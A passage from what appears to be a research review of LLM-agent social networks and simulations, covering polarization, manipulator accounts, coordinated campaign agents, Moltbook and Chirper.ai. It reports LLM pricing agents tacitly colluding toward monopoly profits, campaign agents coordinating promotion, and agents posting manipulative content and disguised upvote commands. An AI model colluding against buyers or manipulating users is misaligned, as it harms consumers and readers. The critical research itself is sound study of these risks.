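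*Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, attributed the results to a "systematic similarity" between people and agents. The published version claims considerably less, as the evidence warrants. It drops "human-like" from the title, calls the tests of interventions hypothesis-generating, and leaves the comparison with human behavior to future work.

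### Six manipulators

Polarization can also be deliberate. *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan, June 2026) examines how much damage a few hostile accounts can do and whether a platform can repair it. Its agents occupy fixed networks taken from Twitter and Reddit data or generated by computer. Each agent has an opinion between −1 and +1, and levels of stubbornness and activity. At each step, one agent writes a post that reflects its opinion, and the agents it can reach read the post and update their own opinions. Most of the simulations used GPT-4.1-mini, and results are averages over ten runs.

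Unlike Piao and colleagues, they separate disagreement from extremity:

polarization = (1/n) Σᵢ (oᵢ − ō)²

extremization = (1/n) Σᵢ |oᵢ|

Here oᵢ is agent i's opinion, ō is the average opinion and n is the number of agents. If half the agents are at −1 and half at +1, extremization and polarization both equal 1. If everyone is at +1, extremization is still 1 but polarization is 0.

The attacker controls up to six accounts. It pushes each account's opinion to the nearer extreme, −1 or +1, and makes the account more active and more stubborn. In the stronger version, the accounts post as often as the model allows and their opinions never change. These accounts raised polarization much more than ones that other agents could still influence. The most effective attack spread its accounts across communities and chose well-connected agents that already leaned the same way as their neighbors. Choosing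 popular accounts without regard to community was less effective.

Six accounts can write a large share of the posts because the chance that an agent posts is its activity level divided by the network's total activity. In a network of 500 agents where ordinary accounts have an average activity of 0.05, six manipulators with an activity of 1 would write about a fifth of all posts. The researchers gave most ordinary agents low activity, as on real platforms, so the result depends partly on manipulators posting far more often than everyone else.

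Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues then tried two kinds of defense, one of which adds moderators to the network. Neutral moderators always post from the middle, while contrarian moderators take the extreme position opposite to their neighbors' prevailing view. Contrarians generally worked better during an attack, but without one they could increase polarization by exposing moderate agents to extreme opinions. A platform would therefore have to detect an attack before using contrarians.

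Other defenses changed the platform for everyone, for instance by adding neutral posts, showing random earlier posts, connecting agents to strangers or hiding half of the extreme posts from each reader. Making all agents more active was notably effective. In the example above, raising ordinary agents' activity from 0.05 to 0.15 would cut the manipulators' share of posts from about 20% to 7.5%. But no defense fully counteracted the manipulators, and polarization generally stayed higher than it was without an attack.

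The general pattern held across three language models, although the size and speed of the effect varied. The network also affected the results. On the Reddit network, which resembles one large community, opinions tended to drift almost entirely to one side. The Twitter network has clearer communities, which may give manipulators better targets. Ties never change in the simulation, so agents can't unfollow a manipulator, and this may make the attack look stronger than it would be on a real platform.

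### What happens without the partisan lines

In October 2026, Michailidis and colleagues, including Törnberg, reused the platform of Larooij and Törnberg but tested the personas instead of the feed. They removed three kinds of statement from the personas, one after another: first the list of people and groups the agent loves or hates, then its party ("You are a strong Democrat"), and then its 2020 vote. Agents kept their demographics, interests, most important issues and general ideology, such as "slightly liberal".

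The main experiments used GPT-4o-mini, 500 agents, 5,000 steps and ten runs per condition. Half of each feed favored posts from the other party. With full personas, almost no cross-party ties formed. As partisan lines were removed from the personas, cross-party ties rose toward 21.5%, the rate in a study of US state legislators on Twitter. The largest change came once the love and hate lists and the party label were all gone. The baseline was higher in Larooij and Törnberg's original study, where about 8% of ties were cross-party and the best of the six redesigns raised that to 13%.

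Removing the same lines only from the public biographies changed little, consistent with the earlier finding that hiding biographies has almost no effect. What an agent read about itself mattered far more than what it read about others. The pattern also held with three other language models and with a chronological feed.

One objection is that the experiment's design partly determines the result. The E-I index sorts agents by party, and an agent that doesn't know its party can hardly choose friends by it. Real voters know their party, so a more mixed network doesn't prove that the shorter persona is more realistic. Michailidis and colleagues also warn against using their method to find a correct persona.

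Other signs, however, suggest that the full personas are too partisan. Before any interaction, every Democratic and Republican agent called members of the other party hypocritical, selfish and mean. Removing the love and hate lists brought the agents' ratings of the two parties into line with the survey, but left these judgments and the almost complete division of the network unchanged. A researcher who checked only the ratings would have considered the agents realistic.

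No version of the personas matched all the human data. With all three kinds of statement removed, 46.0% of Democratic agents and 22.4% of Republican agents said they would follow someone from the other party. In a 2012 Twitter study, 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. With these personas, the agents' ratings of the parties were less polarized than the survey respondents'. The Twitter figures are also an imperfect comparison because they describe legislators and people who follow politicians, who are probably more partisan than ordinary users.

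Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the problem is salience. A survey asks for opinions even on topics the respondent rarely thinks about, but in a persona, each answer becomes an instruction that the model reads before every decision. To test whether other interests would dilute the politics, the researchers told half the agents that they love soccer and half that they hate it. This did not change political separation. As the researchers removed political lines from the personas, however, agents increasingly separated by their feelings about soccer, though never as strongly as they had by party.

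The personas therefore account for much of the partisan separation on this platform. Some comparisons between feeds may still hold, because all six redesigns used the same kind of persona, but the failures are harder to interpret. Showing agents more posts from the other party may have failed because cross-party exposure doesn't work, or because agents whose every prompt describes them as hating the other party's leaders won't follow that party's supporters. Repeating the six redesigns with the shorter personas could distinguish these explanations.

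The agents in the study by Piao and colleagues had no personas, so personas can't explain its results. The setup still contributed, because the researchers assigned each agent a political opinion and told it to persuade others. In the June study, the researchers made the manipulators extreme, so only the changes in the other agents count as a result.

### No reward for attention

None of these simulations rewards agents for engagement. Larooij and Törnberg's comes closest, because popular posts reach more strangers and agents can see an author's follower count. But their paper describes no goal of gaining followers and no feedback that would help an agent gain them. Piao and colleagues' agents try to win arguments but gain nothing if they succeed. Partisan separation and extreme opinions can appear without any competition for attention, so a study that adds such competition has to show that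 the competition makes them worse.

The wording of the personas would affect that study too. If 92 of an agent's 100 followers belong to its own party, nearly all its likes come from that party, and an agent seeking likes has little reason to moderate its posts. If more than a fifth of its followers are opponents, a partisan post could lose it some of their likes. The same reward could therefore lead agents to write partisan posts under one set of personas and have much less effect under another.

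## Collusion and coordinated posting among agents

Agents can collect likes without writing more appealing posts by supporting one another's posts. Researchers describe many such patterns as collusion, but the word covers three kinds of coordination. In ordered coordination, a person tells several agents to work together. In open agreement, agents settle on a plan by exchanging messages. In tacit coordination, agents have no such orders and exchange no messages, but each learns from its rewards that it does better by helping its rivals, or competing less hard against them, as long as they do the same.

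A burst of mutual likes could come from ordered coordination, an open agreement or tacit coordination, so the burst alone doesn't establish which one occurred. Evidence of ordered coordination would be the agents' instructions, or records showing that one person controls the accounts. Evidence of an open agreement would be an offer, an acceptance and a change in behavior that disappears when researchers close the message channel. Tacit coordination is the hardest to establish. Researchers must rule out orders and messages, and show that the agents earn more than they would if each pursued its immediate interest. They must also show that the agents respond to one another, for instance by withdrawing support from an agent that stops giving it. Otherwise, agents that run on the same model and read the same feed may seem coordinated because they independently make the same choices.

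### A simulated influence campaign

Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a political campaign on a network like X. Each run had 50 agents, all using Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents with instructions to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 were ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign.

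In one condition, the campaign agents knew only their goal. In another, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they had the list and met every five steps in a private channel, where they reviewed how their posts had performed and proposed strategies. A separate agent combined the proposals into a common plan. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning |
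|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density of ties among teammates | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in the posts that teammates reshared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Similarity of teammates' original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Reshares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

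Density is the share of possible ties that exist, where a tie means one agent commented on or reshared another's post. Ten agents have 90 possible ties, so the number of actual ties rose from about 67 to 80. Orlando and colleagues measured overlap by listing the posts each agent had reshared and calculating the cosine similarity of each pair of lists. The similarity was only 0.11 for ordinary agents.

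Even agents that knew only their goal gave 82% of their reshares to teammates. Random choice would have given teammates 18%, since they made up 9 of the 49 other accounts. Nobody had told these agents to support one another, but the hashtag probably explains much of the result. Only campaign agents knew it at the start, so any early post containing it came from a teammate, and resharing that post also served the assigned goal.

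Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates produces nearly as much coordination as planning with them. They write that no agents received explicit guidelines for coordination, but in an appendix they describe the prompt that names the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The rise from 82% to 96% may therefore come from the instructions rather than from knowing the teammates. Testing agents with the names but without the instructions would settle this.

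In the planning sessions, agents went beyond their instructions. They proposed promoting posts that were already doing well, keeping to a common message and supporting one another's accounts. These tactics are common in human campaigns and presumably appear in the model's training data. The agents agreed openly to coordinate, but the researchers had set the campaign's goal and convened the meetings.

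Ordinary agents reshared campaign posts more often when the campaign was better organized, but they didn't comment on them more often, and the audience didn't become more diverse. Greater reach could explain the extra reshares, because Usman and Williamson found no reliable advantage for four accounts over one when exposure was equal.

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) also built coordination into its simulation of financial fraud. Each malicious agent's prompt included the number of partners it had and the number of likes and views the group's posts had received. Such experiments can show how well a coordinated group performs, but not whether agents would form one unprompted.

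### Tacit collusion among pricing agents

The clearest evidence of tacit collusion comes from markets, where economists can calculate competitive and monopoly prices. In an early study, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents each set a price in 300 successive periods. They were told to maximize long-run profit, and they could see each other's past prices but could not communicate. Prices settled above the competitive level, and with one wording of the instructions, profits came close to monopoly levels.

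Fish and colleagues also looked for signs that the agents responded to each other. When a rival's previous price was one unit lower, an agent charged about 0.10 less under the wording that led to higher prices and 0.02 less under the other wording. The researchers then reset some runs to an earlier point and replaced the agent's notes with a plan to avoid a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup, so the aim of avoiding a price war appears to have been one cause of the high prices.

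GPT-4 is long out of date, but Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. Average profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The researchers also cite an experiment by Andon Labs in which models that could communicate explicitly agreed to collude.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, extended the test to four sellers and to models from different companies. Lee's index of collusion is

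Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Markets in which every seller ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.24 for a small DeepSeek model. GPT-5 nano captured none of the monopoly gain because its prices drifted above the monopoly level. These were the companies' cheapest models, with reasoning set to a minimum.

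At the monopoly price, each seller earns 0.20 per period. If only one seller cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 that period. Under competition, each seller earns 0.08. In a repeated game, the cut doesn't pay if rivals respond by competing from then on and the seller values next period's profit at least 0.54 times as much as this period's.

The actual agents were not that strict. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest prices, and once prices had settled, it responded to only about one in five new undercuts. It also earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers that undercut it. Some of what the index counts as collusion may therefore be a model's tendency to start with high prices, just as a high starting level of toxicity can be mistaken for escalation. Economists have a similar dispute about older pricing algorithms, which Lee notes can reach high prices merely because they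 explored too few alternatives.

### A platform, its sellers and a biased buyer

A platform can also harm buyers together with sellers it doesn't compete with. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated six sellers, a platform and an AI shopping agent. The platform chose how much its ranking depended on sellers' payments, and the sellers chose how much to pay and how manipulative to make their product descriptions. Both learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds.

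Affonso measured consumers' benefit as the quality of the purchased product minus its price. When only the platform learned, this benefit fell by 27.0% compared with a fair market. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6%, because the platform still ranked by quality and the better sellers could afford more promotion. If the two effects simply added up, the combined loss would be 17.4%. When both learned, it was 37.1%:

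extra harm = 37.1 − (27.0 − 9.6) = 19.7 percentage points

The extra harm fell to 0.7 points when the buying agent considered only quality and price. Both figures measure harm to consumers rather than profit from acting together, and sellers' profits fell.

The simulated platform and sellers used a simple learning algorithm, and the buyer was a formula with biases calibrated to tests of real shopping agents. None of them was a language model. In the buyer's formula, first place in the ranking adds 1.30 to a product's perceived value, while the difference in quality between the best and worst products adds only about 0.1. Removing the biases removes most of what the platform and sellers can exploit, so the drop to 0.7 confirms how the model works but is weak evidence about real buyers.

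It is also debatable whether this is collusion. Affonso points out that neither side needs to reward or punish the other, because each gains by exploiting the buyer whatever the other does. Their incentives are aligned, but neither holds back in the expectation that the other will too.

### From prices to likes

This kind of joint exploitation could easily occur on a social network, where a platform that ranks by engagement and agents that write for engagement can both exploit readers' predictable habits without any agreement. The habits may differ, though. In the song experiment by Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, most models showed no particular preference for the top of a list, but all of them followed visible popularity counts.

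The pricing results apply less directly to vote trading. Sellers that keep prices high are declining to take one another's customers, much like the two posters who kept a truce over sensational posts. Agents that trade votes, by contrast, promote one another and distort the ranking.

If ten agents upvote all of one another's posts, each post gets nine extra votes. Under the Reddit formula, a post that would have had one net upvote now has ten and ranks as if it were 12.5 hours newer. But if every agent belongs to a ring of ten, all posts get the same nine extra votes, and those submitted at the same time keep their original order. Vote traders therefore gain rank only over agents outside their ring, unlike a cartel, which can raise profits at the buyers' expense even when it includes every seller.

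Vote trading also requires agents to know who liked their posts, and many simulations don't provide that information. Sellers in these pricing experiments can see when a rival cuts its price and respond. An agent that sees only the total number of likes can't tell who returned a favor, so it can't withdraw its support from those who didn't.

### "Karma for Karma"

Agents on Moltbook, a Reddit-style network for agents, appeared to trade votes. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) analyzed 228,684 posts from January 28 to February 13, 2026. A language model classifier labeled 18.28% of them harmful. It labeled 12.88% of all posts manipulative, 3.7% toxic and 1.48% malicious, such as scams and attempts to steal passwords. When the researchers checked about 400 posts by hand, they disagreed with the classifier most often about which posts were manipulative.

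On January 31, two Moltbook accounts offered "Karma for Karma" and declared "AI Agents United" in 5,295 posts. Karma is the reputation that accounts earn from votes. They published one post early in the morning, apparently as a test. That afternoon, they published 199 in one minute and, 17 minutes later, 4,999 in another.

A person running a script almost certainly produced the thousands of nearly identical posts that two accounts published in a minute. Agents deciding independently to trade votes would be unlikely to post this way. 10a Labs concludes that a single operator probably controlled both accounts. Moltbook had not yet introduced a test to keep out such automated posting. The same accounts published another 1,884 posts that day containing disguised commands to upvote and follow, an attempt to get votes without giving any in return.

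The posts contain an offer, but 10a Labs presents no evidence that any agent accepted it. Showing acceptance would require voting records in which accounts that upvoted these posts received votes in return.

The two accounts' 7,179 posts also affect the overall figures, since they were 3.1% of the total. If the classifier labeled all of them harmful, harmful posts made up 15.6% of the rest, compared with 18.28% overall, so one person with a script could noticeably change the apparent behavior of a network with 39,500 active accounts.

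In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) look for coordination in the timing of votes and comments, defining a coordination episode as several agents acting on the same post or comment within a few minutes. Posts with such episodes had about six times as many early interactions as similar posts without them. Part of this difference may follow from the definition, which selects posts that received a burst of interactions. A burst can also occur without coordination, because a post is interesting or because many agents check the site on the same schedule. The researchers acknowledge that their labels are not confirmed cases and that coordination does not imply malicious intent.

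### No demonstrated vote trading

Nobody appears to have shown language model agents spontaneously trading votes for engagement. Agents on Moltbook do set up marketplaces where they hire one another for tasks and pay in digital tokens, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). But vote trading can't be common there if, as *Form Without Function* (2026) reports, 97.3% of comments and 53.9% of posts receive no upvotes. A small group of agents could still trade votes without noticeably changing these figures.

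The simulation by Schneider and colleagues allowed most of what vote trading requires. Its 30 agents could vote and send private messages for 15 rounds, and some of their rewards depended on likes. The design also encouraged some reciprocity, because agents were rewarded for answering private messages, and an optional coach could advise an agent to ask others for mentions in return. Schneider and colleagues report no vote trading, and the agents found it harder to learn the rewards that depended on coordination.

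Researchers could test for vote trading on a similar platform by telling each agent which others liked its posts, never mentioning reciprocity, and adding false likes that appear to come from randomly chosen agents. If agents then became more likely to like posts by those who seemed to have liked theirs, they would be returning favors, but perhaps only out of trained politeness. Researchers could conclude that the agents were trading likes for engagement only if the effect were stronger when likes earned a reward than when they earned nothing.

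## Observations of two live networks of agents: Chirper.ai and Moltbook

Chirper.ai and Moltbook are social networks for language model agents. Members of the public create the agents and then leave them to run. Some agents stay active for months among tens of thousands of others, and no researcher sets their goals. That makes the two networks more realistic than a simulation, but researchers can only observe them and can't hide the votes from half the agents or rerun a month with a different feed. Nearly all the evidence is therefore correlational.

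### Who creates the agents and what they can gain

Chirper.ai opened in April 2023 and resembles X. A person writes a short description of a character, the software expands it into a backstory, and the agent then acts without further instructions. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023) reports that the platform first ran on ChatGPT and had more than 45,000 accounts within a few months. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it later used a pool of models. At each turn, the software prompts the agent to choose from a list of actions, such as posting, searching, liking, replying or following. Agents remember their past actions and can collect likes and followers, but the prompt doesn't steer them toward any particular action.

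Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and resembles Reddit, with topic communities, votes and karma. Its agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that people install on their own computers and that can also manage their files and messages. Owners direct their agents to join. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) reports that 184,909 agents had posted or commented by October 6, about 12% of the 1.5 million that the platform had reported as registered.

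OpenClaw has a scheduler, called the heartbeat, that works through a checklist at regular intervals. When an owner adds Moltbook, the agent adds an instruction to its checklist to fetch the file heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it. The file has the agent check the feed and perhaps comment or post. Agents originally did this every few hours, and from February 5 every 30 minutes. Anyone who edits the file can therefore change, within an hour, what thousands of agents do. *Form Without Function* quotes encouragements such as "be the friend who shows up" and notes that taking part brings no payment. Some owners nevertheless had financial motives, and more than half of the posts in the first month were commands to create units of a digital token.

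On March 10, 2026, Meta said it was acquiring Moltbook for an undisclosed price and hiring its founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, according to the Associated Press article *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The team was to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

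### Toxicity and engagement on Chirper.ai

Hashemi and Macy analyzed 7 million English posts written by 32,000 Chirper.ai agents between April 2023 and May 2024. About 31% of the agents wrote at least one post that Perspective API scored above 0.5 for toxicity. A low rate of toxic posts could produce this share, because the average agent wrote about 220 posts. If every agent had written that many, and each post had a one in 600 chance of being toxic, about 31% of agents would have written at least one toxic post.

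Hashemi and Macy measured a post's engagement by adding up its likes, views and comments. Agents with at least one toxic post had somewhat higher average engagement than the others. This could be because agents that post often have more chances both to gain followers and to write something toxic. Comparing posts by the same agent avoids this problem. Among the agents that had posted something toxic, 80% got slightly more engagement on their harmless posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones.

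Toxicity therefore didn't help most agents attract attention. The 20% may include some that had learned to attract it through hostility, but may also include agents with a single toxic post that happened to spread. Also, views measure how many agents saw a post, not how many liked it.

Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing LLM-driven Social Network*, examined a larger sample of 65,856 agents in many languages. They classified 1.3% of posts and comments as toxic and 1.5% as harassment. Abusive posts drew 0.7% more comments than other posts, which Zhu and colleagues present as more active engagement with abuse, but the difference is negligible. Comments on abusive posts were 8.35 times as likely to be abusive themselves, because agents repeated the abuse they were answering. Agents on Chirper.ai therefore seem to have copied hostility more than they rewarded it, which resembles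 Scott and Roberts's finding that their models became more or less toxic depending mainly on the conversations they trained on.

Much of the abuse probably began with creators who wrote abusive descriptions for their agents, but more than a fifth came from agents whose descriptions showed no abusive intent. Agents that often posted abuse had more followers on average than other agents, but followed fewer accounts.

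Zhu and colleagues also compared the agents with users of Mastodon, a network of human users and some labeled bots, using 16 million posts from 2024. On average, 42% of an agent's posts disclosed personal details such as age or job, compared with 23% for people. Agents also mentioned other accounts in 31% of their posts, compared with 3% of posts on Mastodon. Of the agents' 232,858 mentions of accounts outside the sample, 99.83% named accounts that didn't exist, so counting mentions would greatly overstate how much the agents interacted.

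Toxic agents clustered together less than toxic people do. On a scale where 0 means that accounts follow one another regardless of toxicity and 1 means that they follow only their own kind, Hashemi and Macy obtained 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two human networks. Liberal and conservative agents also mixed more than liberal and conservative people, with scores of 0.13 and 0.58 on the same measure, although the agents were more polarized on another index, which compares the paths between the two groups with those within them. Chirper.ai's creators wrote about cats and anime as well as politics, so the mixing supports the idea that partisan personas caused much of the separation on Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform.

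### How Chirper.ai agents changed over a year

Hashemi and Macy found that agents' posts gradually came to resemble their backstories less and the posts of connected agents more. Similarity between connected agents rose to about six times its initial level over a year. It also increased among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so the increase doesn't depend on what their creators wrote. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence but acknowledge that their study can't establish causes.

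The platform's model changes are another possible explanation. If agents move from several models to one, or to models with a more uniform style, connected agents will write more alike even if they never read each other's posts. Unconnected agents would also converge, so measuring their similarity over the same months would help distinguish the two explanations.

A commercial detector also identified the agents' posts as AI-generated with growing confidence over the year. Hashemi and Macy suggest that agents reinforce one another's style, but a change of model could have the same effect. None of these trends shows that agents became more toxic, since an agent that drifts from its backstory toward mild neighbors can become milder.

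### Asking agents to consider harm first

Hashemi and Macy also tested a prompt called Chain of Social Thought, which instructs an agent to think about a post's harmful effects before deciding whether to share it. They selected 500 agents with a history of toxic posts and split them evenly into two groups. They showed each agent a toxic post it had published and asked whether it would share it again. Agents given the prompt were 42% or 43% less willing to do so (the paper gives both figures).

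Hashemi and Macy point out that the experiment measured what agents said they would do, not what they later posted. An agent that has just read a question about harm may also infer which answer is expected. Extra thinking about any subject could also have an effect. In the simulated mayoral election, agents became far less active when asked to reason first, even though the request did not mention harm. A control group asked to think about something neutral, such as the post's grammar, would show how much of the reduction came from considering harm.

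The test also included only toxic posts. On a live platform the step would apply to every post, and the test doesn't show how many harmless ones it would suppress.

### Do upvotes make Moltbook agents post more?

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 Moltbook agents from January 27 to February 28, 2026, and concluded that they respond strongly to social rewards. For each agent, they calculated

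r = posts after the most upvoted post / all posts

and took a value above 0.5 to mean that the agent became more active after its greatest success. They then ranked about 45,000 agents by karma and plotted a moving average. It fell from about 60% among agents with the most karma to about 35% in the middle of the ranking. By this criterion, many agents posted less after their greatest success.

The measure has no control group, and 0.5 isn't the value to expect if upvotes have no effect. Suppose that an agent's most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of its n posts. Since that post itself never counts as coming afterward, the expected share is

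(n − 1) / (2n)

| Posts by the agent | Expected share if upvotes have no effect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 7 | 43% |
| 50 | 49% |

The average agent wrote seven posts. Feng and colleagues note that agents with very little karma posted rarely, so the lower values toward the middle of the ranking could come from short posting histories rather than a weaker response to rewards.

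Chance alone doesn't explain an average of 60%, but Moltbook's early history might. The share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% around February 5, when agents began to check the site more often and posts multiplied. If upvotes became scarcer in the same way, an agent's best-received post would tend to be an early one, and everything it wrote later would count as a response to the reward. On February 9, agents published 356,389 token commands, 96% of that day's posts, and the formula includes these. An agent that had a popular post in the first week and later published token commands would therefore appear highly sensitive to upvotes.

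A better test would compare how often an agent posts in equal periods before and after a successful post, then do the same for similar agents whose posts got few votes.

Feng and colleagues also report that rewards lead agents to depart from their personas. Among 9,214 agents, 71.0% wrote posts that resembled their persona less after their most upvoted post than before it. But resemblance to the persona declined generally, even over an agent's first seven days, so splitting the posts at a random date might also show a decline. Many agents probably begin by introducing themselves, and an introduction would resemble the persona more than later posts do.

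Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, used a control for a related question, whether agents write more of what earns votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest. They then measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved toward the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones:

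net progress = (change in distance from low-scoring posts) − (change in distance from high-scoring posts)

A positive value means the agent is adapting to the votes. As a control, Li and colleagues randomly reassigned the scores among the ten posts and repeated the calculation. The real and reassigned scores gave almost the same distribution, centered on zero, for both meaning and wording. Commenting on a post didn't make an agent's later posts more like that post either.

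These results concern what agents write, not how much, so they don't directly contradict Feng and colleagues. They also depend on votes that carry little information. More than half of Moltbook posts have no upvotes, so the highest- and lowest-scoring posts will often differ by only a vote or two. A small group of agents could also be adapting without noticeably shifting the overall distribution.

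A simpler explanation for the lack of adaptation is that many agents may not have noticed how their posts were doing. The checklist in the instruction file had no step for checking replies to one's own posts until about March 1, after the period covered by the MoltNet data.

### Hostility in threads

Feng and colleagues used a language model to label posts and comments as hostile if they contained open antagonism toward another agent. When a post was hostile, 13.7% of the comments under it were hostile too, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were hostile, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Yet agents seldom escalated. Most hostile comments got no reply, and most replies to them were neutral. Hostile comments were much more common on Reddit.

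Feng and colleagues describe hostility as contagious, which fits the copying on Chirper.ai. The topic could also explain some of the pattern, because a political post attracts hostile comments whether or not it is hostile itself. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding a hostile first comment to randomly chosen threads.

Even if hostility is contagious, it shouldn't grow at these rates. If about a quarter of the replies to a hostile comment are hostile, that comment needs almost four replies on average to produce one more hostile comment. Most hostile comments get no replies, so a quarrel will normally die out. Hostility could grow if comments got more replies, even if the agents stayed the same.

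*Form Without Function*, which covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments up to March 9, describes an even quieter network. In 85.6% of threads with comments, no comment has a reply, and 91.4% of authors never comment in their own thread. Agents left 97.3% of comments without an upvote and cast only 1,084 downvotes on comments. A classifier found no argumentative connection between a comment and the text it answered in 64.55% of cases, support in 34.18% and conflict in 0.01%.

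That last figure is probably much too low. Feng and colleagues found open antagonism in at least 3.6% of comments, and disagreement should be more common than that. De Marzo and colleagues searched for words that express disagreement and found at least one in the comments on 36% of the upvoted posts they examined. Such words can appear in friendly comments, but 36% of discussions is hard to reconcile with one comment in 10,000. The classifier was trained on human debates and social media, so it may miss disagreement in the polite style of language models.

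Agents rarely upvoted comments either, so the scarcity of downvotes doesn't show that they approved of what they read. Much of what they read was objectionable. *Form Without Function* also applied an automatic labeling method to 2.5 million posts and comments and classified 3.1% as toxic, 17.3% as manipulative and 7.2% as malicious. The toxicity figure is close to the 3.7% that 10a Labs found among posts, but the figure for malicious content is almost five times theirs, so the total of 27.6% depends heavily on the method.

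Ten accounts out of 30,528 produced a fifth of this harmful material. They received 368 upvotes for every downvote, which *Form Without Function* treats as a sign that votes fail to penalize harm. But the ratio was 163 for all posts on the platform and 785 for all comments, so voters treated these accounts much like others, neither penalizing the harm nor clearly rewarding it.

In the same data, 29.8% of toxic comments were under toxic posts. *Form Without Function* emphasizes the other 70%, arguing that commenters bring much of the toxicity with them. That may be so, but if about 3% of posts are toxic, as in the sample overall, toxic comments also appeared under toxic posts almost ten times as often as they would by chance.

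### When the instructions changed

Archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files show six changes during the first 40 days. *Form Without Function* compares activity before and after each.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Activity before and after |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Limit of 100 comments a day | No visible difference |
| February 5 | Check the site every 30 minutes | Posts with any comment: 90.1% to 32.0% |
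| February 8 | Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent: 32.9 to 4.0 |
| February 14 | No cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Such posts per day: 24,055 to 4,167 |
| February 25 | Puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 to 31,629 |
| About March 1 | New checklist with a rule against posting out of habit | Posts per day: 33,868 to 17,616 |

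*Form Without Function* concludes that hard limits work, while agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the checklist. The agents' software fetches the file and follows its instructions, so the file very likely has some influence. The comparisons are much weaker evidence for the size of the effects, because Moltbook was changing rapidly for other reasons.

For example, the limits of February 8 allowed new agents 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day. Average comments fell from about 29 to 0.4, far below the limit, while average posts stayed at 3.6, above it. The limit could have caused such a large drop in comments if a few accounts had previously written most of them. But the token rush began the next day, and the number of new agents almost tripled. Many newcomers were probably scripts that only posted tokens, and they would have lowered the average number of comments even without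 a limit.

Posts promoting cryptocurrency in the main community fell by 83% after the ban on them, but most of the drop was part of a general decline in posting. Their share of the community's posts only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, so other posts must have fallen by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500. The share later fell to 15.1%, so the ban may have worked slowly, but it rose to 53.1% after the changes of February 25.

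The platform had long encouraged upvoting, and in March the new checklist made it an explicit step, telling agents to upvote whatever they "genuinely enjoy". The share of comments with an upvote rose only slightly, from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the data cover just four days after the change.

Moltbook is a poor test of competition for engagement because, in its busiest weeks, the checklist had no step for upvoting others or checking replies to one's own posts. Agents therefore had little opportunity to compete for approval.

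### Eight months of activity

De Marzo and colleagues extend the Moltbook record to October 6, 2026, with 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments. The number of weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 soon after the launch and then fell by more than 90%. By October, agents were writing about 10,000 posts a day. Most studies of Moltbook therefore describe an unusual opening period.

Downvotes stayed rare, at 0.31% of 13.5 million votes. Upvotes did not keep pace with discussion:

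average upvotes ∝ (number of comments)^0.79

On Moltbook, a thread with ten times as many comments has about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether arguments might explain this, since an objection can attract replies without winning approval. Larger threads contained disagreement more often, but agreement increased too, and the balance between them hardly changed. Adding six features of the comments, including disagreement, to the model raised the share of the variation in upvotes that it explained only from 13.4% to 14.1%, so an agent looking for upvotes would have gained almost nothing by starting an argument.

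De Marzo and colleagues excluded 33,578 posts that bots had flooded with repetitive comments. These were 0.8% of posts but held about half of all the stored comments. Statistics that cover every comment, such as the earlier figure of 97.3% without an upvote, may therefore partly reflect scripted spam rather than conversation between agents.

### How much came from people

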